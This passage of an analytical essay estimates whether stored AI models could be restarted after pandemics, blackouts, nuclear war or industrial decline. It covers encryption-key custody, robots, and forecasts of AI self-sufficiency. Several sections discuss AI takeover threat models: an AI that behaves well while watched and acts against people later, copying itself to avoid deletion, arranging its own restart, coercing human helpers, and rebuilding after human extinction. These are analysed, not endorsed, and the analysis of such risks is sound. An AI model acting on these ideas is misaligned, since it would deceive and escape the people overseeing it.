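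Mismatched software doesn't always produce an error message. If the driver is too old for the inference software, or the inference software is too old for the model, the program usually stops with an error. A tokenizer from another model may load without an error and result in nonsense, because the same number stands for different word-pieces in the two models. Wrong markers around messages are harder to notice, since the model may still write fluent text but follow instructions badly.

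Setting up the software takes minutes on a server that was already running the model, because everything needed is on its disk. Starting with an empty disk and no internet could take weeks, because installation programs normally download dozens of packages, each in a particular version. Anyone who wants to be able to restart a model after a disaster should therefore store the complete software with the weights and test the installation offline.

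The revival of ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, shows how much skilled people can reconstruct when part of the software is missing. ELIZA matched a user's sentences against a script and turned them into replies, most famously in the style of a psychotherapist. Programmers made many imitations, but the original code went unseen for at least 50 years. In 2021 the researcher Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of it among Weizenbaum's papers (Lane, Hay and colleagues, *ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

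The original computer, an IBM 7094, was no longer available, but enthusiasts had already written a program that imitates it and had its operating system running. The code for ELIZA and its supporting functions came to about 2,600 lines, mostly without comments. Text-recognition software could not read the old printing reliably, so two members of the team typed in most of the code by hand.

Some functions were missing altogether. One, LETTER, did not appear in the archive or in any manual. The team worked out from the code that used it that LETTER sorted characters into 14 categories, and wrote a replacement. They also rebuilt a missing part of the operating system from old source code. ELIZA then started a conversation and crashed. After much searching, they traced the fault to a single missing character. On 21 December 2024 the program could hold a conversation again, and 96 per cent of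 the running code matched the printouts exactly.

People could probably rewrite missing inference software in a similar way, because a model's calculations are repetitive and researchers publish many of the designs. No one could reconstruct missing weights, and keeping a large model on paper would be impractical. Kimi K3 would fill about a billion pages at 3,000 characters a page, with each character standing for four bits.

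ELIZA's age also made it easier to run. The IBM 7094 was so slow that an ordinary modern computer can easily imitate it. A modern model needs far more computing power than most surviving machines would have. The team also had electricity, archives, experts on the old languages and years to finish.

### Why a key can decide the outcome

If the stored weights are encrypted, even a perfect copy is unusable without the key, the secret number needed to unscramble the file. AES-256, a common encryption method, uses a 256-bit key, so there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. A billion computers that each tested a trillion keys a second would need about 2 × 10^48 years to try half of them.

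Companies normally store the decryption key apart from the encrypted weights, since a thief who took both could use the model. Typically, one key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts that key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the decryption itself. When a server needs the model, it proves its identity to a key service over the network. The service checks that the server has permission, uses the module to decrypt the weights' key, and sends that key to the server.

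When everything is running, this takes less than a second. After a long shutdown, almost any part could fail. The digital certificates that prove a server's identity expire, often within months. A server whose clock has reset may reject certificates that are still valid. Some security modules erase their keys if they detect tampering or if their internal battery runs out. The key service may also run in another company's data centre, or keep its own records on a disk that nobody can decrypt until the service is running.

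Some decryption keys are tied to one machine. A common form of disk encryption stores its key in a chip on the server's motherboard and releases it only if the machine starts up in the expected way. Moving the disk to a healthy server leaves the data locked unless someone kept a recovery key. Other systems release a key only after verifying that the GPU is genuine and running approved software, which may require an online service from the manufacturer.

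Careful companies keep backups of master keys, often divided among several people. Suppose there are five cards in five places and any three can restore the key. If each holder is available with independent probability p, the chance of restoring it is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each holder has a 90 per cent chance of being available, the chance of recovering the key is 99.1 per cent, so the arrangement is very reliable in normal times. If a catastrophe cuts each holder's availability to 10 per cent, the chance of recovery falls to 0.9 per cent. Dividing a key therefore protects it well against a lost card or a dishonest employee, but gives little protection if most of the holders die. Survivors might still find the cards, but they would need to know what to look for and have any passwords that go with them.

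Developers publish few details about how they store keys, so it's impossible to say how often a closed model would stay locked after a disaster. An unencrypted copy on one engineer's drive would bypass all the other precautions. A running server also holds a decrypted copy in memory, but that copy disappears when the power fails. Closed models include the most capable ones, and the measures that protect them from theft also make them harder to restart.

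### Loading, checking and reconnecting

Kimi K2 Thinking takes up 594 GB, so it would fit in the 1,128 GB of memory on eight H200 GPUs. At 5 GB a second, a reasonable speed for a good flash drive, loading it would take about two minutes. Calculating checksums first might add 10 to 20 minutes.

Kimi K3 would not fit, but the same server could hold the rest of the model in its 2 TB of ordinary memory and run it more slowly. An ordinary computer could in principle keep most of the weights on its flash drive and read each part as needed. The model uses 104 billion parameters for each word-piece, or about 55 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter. Reading that much at 5 GB a second takes 11 seconds, so an answer of 300 word-pieces would take nearly an hour, or almost a day from a hard disk.

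A model can load and still not work properly. The best check is to ask it questions whose answers were recorded before the disruption. Lane and colleagues tested ELIZA with a conversation that Weizenbaum had published in 1966, and the revived program reproduced it except in two places. They also found that typing a number could crash it, a fault that would have been very hard to find by reading the code. Large models can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so several hundred questions with a known score test them better than one exact conversation.

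The last step is to connect the model to information and equipment. A keyboard and screen, which take minutes to attach, are enough for a person to ask how to purify water. Somebody also has to tell the model about the disruption or give it access to current data. Controlling a pump or a power station would require sensors, network connections, passwords and a machine that accepts commands, and physical work would require people or robots. Each control connection could take days to repair, and some of the connected systems may no longer exist.

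### Two restarts side by side

The table compares Kimi K2 Thinking on one air-cooled server with a closed frontier service. The closed service is a composite based on common practice, not one company. The times are rough estimates for undamaged equipment and skilled staff.

| Step | Open-weight model on one eight-GPU server | Closed service with encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find a copy | On the server's disk, or up to an hour from a portable drive | In a storage system that has to be running first; hours to days |
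| Supply power | 10 kW from a local generator; about an hour | 1.2 MW for one cluster unit, from large generators or a restored grid; hours to days |
| Restore cooling | Outside air and the server's fans; minutes | Pumps, coolant and outdoor equipment; hours to days |
| Boot | About ten minutes, no network needed | Switches, storage and login services in order; hours to days |
| Match the software | Minutes if already installed; weeks from an empty disk | Internal software on many machines; hours to days |
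| Decrypt | Nothing to do, unless the owner encrypted the disk | Seconds if the key service works; impossible if the key is lost |
| Load and check | Under an hour | About an hour per server, plus tests of the whole service |
| Reconnect | Minutes for a keyboard and screen | Days for accounts and outside connections, if they still exist |

If each of the eight steps had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only 43 per cent of the time (0.9^8). In practice, people can retry most steps with another generator, server or driver version, so the chance of success rises with the time and spare parts they have. Retrying doesn't help if the key is lost or the last copy is destroyed.

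Survivors who reached a closed company's data centre could use its equipment without solving that problem. They could erase the disks of one air-cooled server, connect it to a generator and install an open-weight model from a portable drive.

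## Who would carry out the restart

A dormant model is only a file, so someone or something else has to restart it. This could be surviving people, automatic systems that start machines when power returns, another AI that never lost power, or robots. Today only people can do the whole job on damaged or unfamiliar equipment. An automatic system can restart an undamaged server, and a running AI can start a model on any undamaged machine it can reach over a network, but neither can dry out a flooded rack.

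### Surviving people

People can already do every step of a restart, from finding a drive to connecting a generator. But there may be no one with the right skills who is alive, close to working equipment and free to spend time on the work.

If one person in 10,000 could get an open-weight model running without the internet, which is a guess, about 820,000 people could do it today. If a disaster killed half the world's population at random, about 410,000 people with this skill would remain, and a lack of skill would rarely be the obstacle. If only one person in 10,000 survived, about 82 people with this skill would remain worldwide, and most would be busy finding food and water.

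Survivors would probably start with a small model. A 50-watt laptop can run one with a few billion parameters, and a large solar panel with a battery can power the laptop. A model this small is far less capable than Kimi K3, but it could still explain how to disinfect water or help someone work out why a pump won't start.

That kind of help is the most likely reason for a restart. A model can answer a question from someone who doesn't know the technical term to look up, and it can adapt its advice to the parts that person has. This would be more valuable if the local doctor and electrician were dead. But models also produce false answers that sound confident, and survivors would have fewer ways to check a drug dose. For many questions, a downloaded copy of the English Wikipedia would be a safer source. It takes up roughly 100 GB with pictures and could be read on a phone.

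A government in a bunker or an armed group might want a model to plan operations or break into computer systems. Other survivors might blame AI for the disaster and destroy every copy they found. One group with a copy and a machine to run it could restart a model even if every other group refused. It would need enough electricity for that model, though, and its neighbours could cut the power cable.

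### Automatic systems

Many servers have a setting that switches them on when electricity returns. The operating system can then start the inference software, which loads the weights, and another program can restart that software if it crashes. On a server with an unencrypted disk, the whole sequence can run without anyone in the building. Owners use these settings routinely because short power cuts are common.

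Automation handles only the failures its designers expected. A standby generator can start by itself but can't refuel itself. A circuit breaker may stay off until someone resets it, and an encrypted disk may stay locked until someone enters the password. Even if everything works, a chatbot computes nothing until a message arrives. The restored model would act without one only if its software gave it a task, as some agent software does on a schedule.

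Spacecraft are a good test of automatic restarts because nobody can visit them. The European Space Agency's Philae lander came to rest in the shade on a comet in November 2014, and its batteries ran out within three days. Seven months later, the comet was closer to the Sun, the lander's solar panels produced enough power, and it switched itself on and sent data. Contact was intermittent and ended within a month. NASA's Opportunity rover, which lost power in a dust storm on Mars in June 2018, should also have restarted when its batteries recharged. It never did, although engineers sent it more than a thousand commands over eight months.

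Engineers designed both machines to recover without anyone touching them, and both used very little power. A small computer with its own solar panel and battery is much more like Philae than a data centre is. Such a computer might well restart by itself after a long period in the dark, but it could run only a small model.

### Another AI that kept power

A disruption might spare some data centres, perhaps in another country or next to a hydroelectric dam. An AI running there could do much of the software work needed for a restart. With the right passwords, it could copy weights over a network, install the matching software and start the model on another machine. It could also switch on some servers remotely, because many contain a small management computer that accepts commands while the rest of the server is off.

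That management computer needs electricity and a network connection too. The AI could therefore restart only machines that were already in fairly good condition, and it could not restart those in a building without power unless people or robots went there. It might also have no reason to revive another company's model when it could run more copies of itself on the same hardware.

An AI that kept its electricity would still need the power supply maintained. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI unable to replace all humans remains vulnerable because it needs constant electricity. A hydroelectric dam might run unattended for a while, but someone eventually has to clear debris from the intakes and repair the turbines.

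An AI might in principle arrange its own restart in advance, by persuading people to help or relying on software to start it later. The restart would still depend on people, automation, another AI or robots, with the limits described above. The AI would have to make these arrangements while people could still discover them, and it couldn't fix them if they went wrong while it was dormant.

### Robots

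A robot alone isn't enough to carry out the restart, because a person, a running AI or software on the robot has to control it. A dormant model can't do that, but a running AI could use a capable robot to refuel a generator, replace a power supply or carry a drive to another building.

Humanoid robots get most of the attention because most buildings and tools are designed for human bodies. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss these robots in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk magazine. They agree that today's humanoids are not very useful but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main weakness is the software that controls the body. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands.

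As Lee understands it, dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots because it is mostly physics. Picking up something fragile is much harder for a robot, since it has to apply exactly the right force. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many directions. The interviewer, Clara Collier, summarised a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that existing sensors can't record the touch signals a robot would need to learn from. She added the usual reply that other sensors might make up for this, as laser scanners help self-driving cars do without human eyes.

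Results from factories are more encouraging, though they come from the robots' manufacturers. The American company Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for about 11 months. They loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 52 days of non-stop work. They repeated one narrow task in a staffed factory, and Figure said the forearm failed most often. The Chinese company UBTech has shown a robot that changes its own battery in about three minutes, which would be useful in an empty building if the charging station still had power. Newer robots probably do better, but both demonstrations were far simpler than repairing a power station.

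Manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, according to Cotra. Market researchers' estimates for 2025 fit that range, at roughly 13,000 to 18,000. The number available for work also depends on how long each one lasts:

working robots = robots made per year × average working life in years

If factories make 10,000 robots a year and each lasts ten years, the world will eventually have 100,000 working robots, but only about 190 if each lasts a week. Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. This calculation counts such a robot as lost, which undercounts working robots if someone can fit a new motor on the spot. After a disaster, however, the factory and its technicians might be gone.

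### What dormancy costs the model

A model's weights do not change in storage, so after ten years they would contain no information about who had survived or which power stations still worked. Some of their older information would remain useful, because survivors would probably still be using equipment from before the disaster. The people who restarted the model could know a good deal about it, but it would start with no information about them.

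A stored AI model can't protect its copies. Anyone who finds a drive holding one can wipe it to make room for something else, or lock it away for good. Survivors who want to use the model can set conditions, such as running it on a computer with no network and switching it off every evening. They can change its behaviour with further training before using it for anything important. They can also restore the original weights after each test and question the model again, and it will retain nothing from the previous session.

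Its chance of ever running again depends on whether revival or loss comes first. If people revive the model at a constant yearly rate r, and the last usable copy disappears at a constant yearly rate d, then:

chance of revival before loss = r ÷ (r + d)

If the yearly rate of revival is 0.05 and the yearly rate of loss is 0.10, the chance that a stored model is revived before it is lost is one in three. Both rates are illustrative, and the real loss rate would rise as drives and computers aged. People might try harder to save a more capable model, but a dormant model could not change either rate itself.

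A dormant model is very different from a running AI that bides its time. Such an AI might behave well while people could easily stop it, then act against them when it had a better chance. It would not have to compute continuously, since a model in everyday use could tend to cooperate until the circumstances seemed right. Each new task would give it information about those circumstances, which a dormant model does not get.

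| | Dormant model | Running AI that bides its time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | None | Needed whenever it computes |
| New information | None | Whatever its users and connections provide |
| Response to a threatened deletion | None | Could try to copy itself, if it had access |
| Who chooses the moment | Whoever restarts it | The AI, within the limits of its access |
| How people might discover its intentions | Testing it after a restart | Monitoring its behaviour, or testing it |

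A long blackout would end this kind of waiting too, because the AI would then depend on outsiders like any other stored model.

### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

If everyone died, only machines could restart a dormant model. AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would probably doom a running AI too, because it would lose the labour that maintains it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second, and AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict.

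AI Impacts accepts that a very intelligent AI might work out how to run the supply chain, but says the AI could not be confident of this without practice. Even robots with hands as good as a person's would not remove the doubt, because most people have good hands and still need years to learn a skilled trade. An AI with long-term goals would be risking everything on skills it had never tested.

An AI could first test its ability to make chips or run its own grid, but people would notice this much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. This point is reasonable for secret factories, but weaker if companies automate their factories anyway to save money, because the AI would then gain practice openly, with its owners' encouragement.

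An AI could also coerce or persuade the people with the skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than winning over a small, selected group, since the experts live all over the world and have different loyalties. The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power by killing everyone, but concedes that some people kill others and then themselves.

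A reader replying to the AI Impacts post objects that it never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them. The reader suggests imagining a person with the influence that companies may give AI within a decade or two, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company. That person could presumably do something to help an AI keep running without people, and an AI capable of killing everyone might also be able to see that it should prepare first.

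The reply weakens the claim that an AI would always destroy itself by killing everyone, but it supports the claim that an AI would do so if it acted without preparation. It also has little bearing on accidental disasters. If an engineered disease or a nuclear war killed everyone next month, no AI would have chosen the date, and any surviving AI would have only the robots and factories already in place.

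### A solar panel and two robots

Some people think that a capable AI could recover from very little. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended this view in the comments under his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He imagined that everyone on Earth had died, leaving one chip running an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The chip had a solar panel, and the AI remotely controlled two robots.

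The robots would search houses and data centres for parts. Each chip and solar panel they brought back could run another copy of the AI, and each robot they built would add to the workforce. If one robot broke, another would repair it. Byrnes points out that solar panels can work for 30 years and that the dead would leave behind hundreds of millions of usable chips. Students have already built fingerless, remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal.

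A reader replied that power would fail first, with the grid collapsing within days and the AI having nothing to run on after about two weeks. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He acknowledged that many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but thought a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and spare wiring. The reader had missed that the panel was independent of the grid, and then accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

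The reader's concession was reasonable for the AI that Byrnes describes, but current models need far more electricity. A large 400-watt panel averages roughly 70 watts over day and night, so an eight-GPU server that draws 10.2 kilowatts at full load would need about 150 panels to run continuously, with batteries for the night. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3 would need about 1,200 panels. Solar farms have many more panels than that and could supply the electricity, but someone would have to connect the servers to one before the AI could run.

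Building more robots is also harder than the thought experiment suggests. A robot made from car parts would probably be less precise than the one that built it, and any robot it built could be worse still. Meanwhile, the original robots would wear out. The AI could avoid this by salvaging factory-made motors and repairing good robots instead of copying bad ones, but it would need a reasonably skilled pair of hands to start with.

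Eventually the AI would run out of salvaged chips and have to make new ones. Byrnes thinks it could use a simpler process than today's factories, which are designed to make chips cheaply in huge numbers. One option is to draw each pattern with a beam of electrons. This is too slow to be profitable for human companies, but an AI with enough salvaged chips to last decades could wait. Nobody has tested whether an AI could build this industry from scrap, and most of the disagreement is about how inventive the AI would be.

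Byrnes also starts with an AI that is already running, with a working panel and two robots under its control. Nothing in his example would start a model stored on a disk in a cupboard. The example shows how a very capable AI might recover once something had restarted it, if it had some way to move objects.

### When could AI do without human labour?

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a milestone at which a population of AI systems, with its supporting robots and industry, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This goes well beyond restarting a server. To avoid losing power, the AI systems would have to maintain power stations and buildings. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then chips, and build new data centres.

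An AI could survive for a long time without meeting this definition. A single server with enough sealed spare GPUs might run for 50 years, and the robots maintaining it would not need to be able to make chips. Self-sufficiency matters once the spares run out. Cotra's milestone also depends on what people have already built. An AI might be clever enough to run a power station through robots, but if humans were still doing that work when they died, it might not be able to build the robots in time.

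Cotra and Lee give very different forecasts:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term forecast | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than 10 per cent within 20 years |
| Other estimates | Possible within 5 years | Median of 50 years; 10 to 20 per cent chance of never |
| Main reason | Companies are automating physical work and software at the same time, while AI gets more intelligent | Progress in the physical world takes longer than people expect |

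The five-year possibility is from Cotra's essay. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that in March 2026, two months after publishing predictions about AI progress, she wrote that she had again underestimated AI capabilities. That is some evidence that her forecasts aren't too optimistic about software, but little evidence about robots.

Lee bases much of his caution on machines that already work. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and low profits held them back. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless. Brooks likewise argues that making a technology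 work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 in the first year, the total after n years would be:

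total robots made = 10,000 × (2^n − 1)

That gives a million robots in just under seven years and 100 million in a little over 13. Lee accepts that manufacturing becomes predictable once such a trend has started, but says that repairability doesn't improve on the same schedule. He also doubts that the trend has begun, because he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough. So the two forecasts of robot numbers differ more over when the growth starts than over how fast it is.

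#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's other main argument concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn at work and never fully write down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

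Cotra has two answers. Companies may train AI on these tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results, because automating the work would be profitable. AI may also become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment. Lee agreed that companies would pursue both. He doubted that replacing the workers would make an existing factory much more productive, but Cotra had argued that chipmakers are struggling to expand fast enough.

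Collier raised the harder problem that a chip factory depends on thousands of other products, and that nobody has the same incentive to automate all of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of this work, much as language models learned to write both essays and code from the same broad training. The robots would have to handle new tasks too, because in a world without people, faults would soon arise that nobody had trained them to fix.

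Cotra thinks a much more intelligent AI might avoid the need for large numbers of humanoid robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such machines could take decades to develop. None exists yet, so this possibility widens the range of plausible dates more than it supports an early one.

#### How many people would AI still need?

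Full self-sufficiency is an extreme case, and Cotra expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy. One such milestone is an AI population that still needs some human labour but not much human expertise. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AIs would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

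Cotra suggested that a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee first estimated tens of millions of workers. He later said he didn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions, but was confident that thousands would be too few. Robots might do 99 per cent of a job, but somebody would have to be present for the rest, and the jobs are far apart. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

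Their estimates are guesses, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people it needs. She guesses that tens of millions of people sustain the current AI population. She would watch whether that number falls, because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might find enough willing helpers or coerce people into helping. Lee would pay more attention to the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. If factories became much more automated but few companies bought humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still doing essential work.

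## Which disruptions stored AI could outlast

A pandemic, a worldwide blackout or a nuclear war could kill billions of people and leave most stored models readable. But none of them would be likely to kill everyone and leave computers working. Computers would last longest in places with sound buildings and their own electricity, and people would do best there too.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates three outcomes that people often conflate when arguing about catastrophe. In extinction, everyone is dead. In irreversible collapse, people may still be alive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may even be prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Only extinction would leave a restarted model with no human opposition, since even scattered survivors of a collapse could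 smash a server.

### A pandemic that spares the equipment

A pandemic is the most favourable case for stored AI, because it kills the people who maintain the machines without damaging the machines themselves. Electricity companies faced a mild version in 2020. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic*, most of their disaster plans were of little use against COVID-19, which had no geographical limits, lasted a long time and posed no immediate threat of physical damage. Grid operators worried instead that power stations, substations and lines could fail if huge numbers of essential workers fell ill. In April 2020 the body that monitors the security of the US grid warned that there might be too few employees to direct the flow of electricity safely, according to Vasquez's *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst* (2020).

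The COVID-19 pandemic did not cause widespread blackouts in 2020. Grid operators split control-room staff into teams that never met, and under the strictest plans staff stayed inside the control room with no outside contact. But COVID-19 killed about one in a hundred or fewer of the people it infected, so 2020 is weak evidence about whether the power would stay on during an outbreak of a disease that kills most people.

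Suppose a control centre has 40 trained operators and could keep going with ten of them working long shifts. A disease that killed half the population would leave about 20, which is enough. One that killed nine in ten would leave about four, too few to run the whole system. Demand for electricity would fall too, so they might still run a small part of it, such as one dam supplying the nearest town, after disconnecting the rest.

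A pandemic that killed nine in ten people worldwide would leave about 820 million, more than the world's population in 1700. If one person in 10,000 could get an open-weight model running, as guessed earlier, about 82,000 survivors could do it. Survivors would also have roughly ten times as many computers and solar panels per person as before. They would therefore very likely restart a model somewhere within the first year or two, and they could also switch it off.

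A deadlier disease improves a stored model's chances of being restarted only up to a point, because each person who dies might have opposed the restart but could also have carried it out. If the disease killed everybody, the files would be undamaged but would almost certainly never be run again, unless an AI with capable robots still had power.

### Regional and worldwide blackouts

Texas came close to a complete grid collapse in February 2021, when extreme cold stopped many power plants while demand for heating was high. The shortage of generation lowered the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which stayed below 59.4 hertz, 1 per cent under the normal value, for more than four minutes (Practical Engineering, 2022). Protective switches disconnect power plants after nine minutes below that level. Operators prevented this and kept the grid running by cutting off customers, but the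 state later counted 246 deaths from the storm and its outages.

A regional outage like the one in Texas has almost no effect on whether a model survives. Large AI companies run their models in several data centres, so users elsewhere might notice nothing. The disks in Texas would also keep their contents for years without power. People in the affected region can die within days, but people outside it can send help, and could also oppose an AI.

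A worldwide blackout would need a cause that reached many separate grids, because a fault usually stops at the edge of its grid. The causes usually suggested are a severe solar storm, a war or a coordinated cyberattack. Most data centres would stop within a few days, when their generators ran out of fuel. Small models could run on solar-powered laptops from the first day.

Power would probably return first around hydroelectric dams, where a few operators can start a plant without outside electricity. Farmers, pump operators and anyone with a server would want that electricity, and whoever controlled the dam would decide whether a large model ran. It is therefore hard to imagine a model being restarted unopposed during a blackout, since it would depend on the same few power stations that the survivors had gathered around.

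The length of a worldwide blackout would depend mostly on whether large power transformers survived. If they did, engineers could restore the grid section by section over days or weeks. If thousands burnt out at once, the outage could last for years, because the factories that make replacements would also need power. The number of deaths in that time is very uncertain, because nobody knows how far stored grain would make up for smaller harvests.

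### Nuclear war and famine

Nuclear war is the only one of these cases that destroys many copies directly. How much this matters depends on how many copies exist. Suppose a war had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. With 100 copies, the chance of losing them all would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, and with 1,000 it would be negligible. A closed model stored in five data centres, each with a 70 per cent chance of destruction, would have a 0.7^5, or 17 per cent, chance of being lost. The real chance is probably higher, because the countries that own the leading models are likely targets, and whoever held the decryption keys might be dead.

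The famine study described earlier estimates that more than 5 billion people would die after a war between the United States and Russia, and over a billion would survive. Many of the survivors would be in the southern hemisphere, which is far from the targets and would cool less. New Zealand, for example, produces more food than its people eat and gets over half its electricity from dams. Someone there has almost certainly downloaded a popular open-weight model.

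A restart after a nuclear war would most probably happen in a southern country that still had a government, an army and an electricity company. That country would be short of parts, because no southern country makes advanced GPUs. Soot would also reduce solar power for AI and harvests for people in the same years.

### A slow decline of industry

People could clearly outlast AI if industry declined slowly. Chip factories might close over several generations because the population was shrinking, governments had banned advanced AI, or trade had broken down. People could still have enough food. The model files would survive as long as people kept copying them, but the machines that run them would wear out one by one.

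The unwritten knowledge behind chip-making, which AI Impacts stresses, could disappear too. Some engineers might survive a sudden disaster, but a factory that hires no apprentices for 40 years has nobody left who has done the work.

Some GPUs could still work a century after production stopped. If they failed at a constant 9 per cent a year, about 120 out of every million would remain, and at 3.2 per cent a year, about 41,000 would. Fewer would last that long if chips fail faster as they age, though owners could preserve more by sealing some away as spares.

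The philosopher William MacAskill has sketched a decline of this kind, in which a popular movement bans advanced AI, birth rates stay low, and by 2400 the few hundred million people left can no longer make advanced chips. Low birth rates could shrink the population that much by then. If women had 1.5 children each instead of the 2.1 that keep a population steady, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before. The population would fall from 8.2 billion to 300 million in about ten generations, or 300 years.

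The scenario's weak point is its assumption that birth rates would stay so low for 300 years. A reader replied to MacAskill that groups with many children would gradually replace groups with few. Automation could also keep factories open with fewer workers. The scenario is therefore less likely than it looks from the arithmetic alone, but AI could still disappear this way, without any disaster.

### The cases side by side

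In the table, an asterisk marks an inferred entry. The other entries come from measurements, published models or a stated assumption. "Well-kept hard drives" means drives stored in a dry building at a moderate temperature.

| Case | Time | People | Files | Machines | Restart capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills nine in ten | 1 month | Many ill or dying* | Intact | Undamaged, but short of staff* | Skilled people ill or busy* |
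| | 1 year | 820 million (assumed) | Intact, apart from some worn flash | Mostly usable; backup batteries failing* | About 82,000 skilled people* |
| | 10 years | About 900 million* | About four-fifths or more of well-kept hard drives | Usable if sealed; many lost to damp* | Good for small models, patchy for large ones* |
| | 100 years | About 2.2 billion* | 8 to 48 per cent of well-kept hard drives* | Few or none* | Requires newly made computers* |
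| Worldwide grid failure | 1 month | Most alive, many without clean water* | Intact | Mostly undamaged but off* | Laptops, solar panels, a few generators* |
| | 1 year | Very uncertain; harvests down 15 to 37 per cent | Intact, apart from some worn flash | Mostly usable* | Small grids around dams* |
| | 10 years | Very uncertain; harvests down 35 to 48 per cent if power is still off | About four-fifths or more of well-kept hard drives | Usable if sealed or in use* | Good wherever power has returned* |
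| | 100 years | Recovering* | 8 to 48 per cent of well-kept hard drives* | Few or none* | Requires newly made computers* |
| Nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 1 month | Hundreds of millions dead* | Destroyed near targets, intact elsewhere* | The same* | Undamaged countries* |
| | 1 year | Billions starving | Little further loss* | Short of power in the north* | Undamaged countries* |
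| | 10 years | Over a billion* | About four-fifths or more of surviving, well-kept hard drives | Mostly in undamaged countries* | Undamaged countries, short of parts* |
| | 100 years | Perhaps 3 billion* | 8 to 48 per cent of surviving, well-kept hard drives* | Few or none* | Requires newly made computers* |
| Slow decline of industry | 1 month to 1 year | Almost no change* | Intact | Almost no change* | Normal* |
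| | 10 years | Slightly fewer* | Safe if owners keep copying them* | Older and harder to replace* | Normal* |
| | 100 years | A few billion* | Safe if owners keep copying them* | Mostly worn out if factories have closed* | Shrinking with the stock of chips* |

No hard drive is a century old yet, so the range of 8 to 48 per cent is extrapolated from the old drives at Iron Mountain, about four-fifths of which were still readable after roughly 30 years. If drives fail at a constant rate, the share that survives a century is 0.8^(100/30), or 48 per cent. If the failure rate rises in proportion to age, the exponent becomes (100/30)², and the share falls to 8 per cent. The population figures for a century assume growth of 1 per cent a year after the disaster.

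A sudden disaster kills most of its victims in the first two years, whereas disks and chips take decades to fail. Stored AI therefore has its greatest relative advantage between about one and ten years after the event, when the population is near its lowest point and most of the equipment still works. The argument that AI could outlast humanity is most plausible then, but even in those years the table lists hundreds of millions of survivors. The advantage shrinks afterward, as people have children and the old machines keep failing.

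### Cutting the power on purpose

People might also cut the power themselves to stop an AI that had escaped their control. This would stop the running instances but not erase the stored weights, so anyone with a copy could restart the model once the power returned.

*You Can't Just Unplug Superintelligence* compares an escaped AI to computer viruses, including the Morris Worm of 1988, ILOVEYOU of 2000 and several later ones. It says that unplugging machines did little because the software was already multiplying, and argues that an advanced AI would be equally hard to contain.

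The comparison holds for storing a model but not for running one. ILOVEYOU was about 10 kilobytes long and worked on an ordinary office computer. The Kimi K3 file is roughly 150 million times larger and would take a week to upload over a home connection at 20 megabits a second. The model also needs dozens of specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Copies of such a model could be stored almost anywhere, but it would run mainly in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so a power cut could stop it, at least for a while.

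#### A nuclear pulse as a last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three far more extreme actions that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and the release of special AI tools to fight the rogue system. He considered only an AI that had spread or was about to spread around the world, and that posed an imminent and catastrophic danger. He also assumed that it might be able to function without people to maintain it, which no current AI can do.

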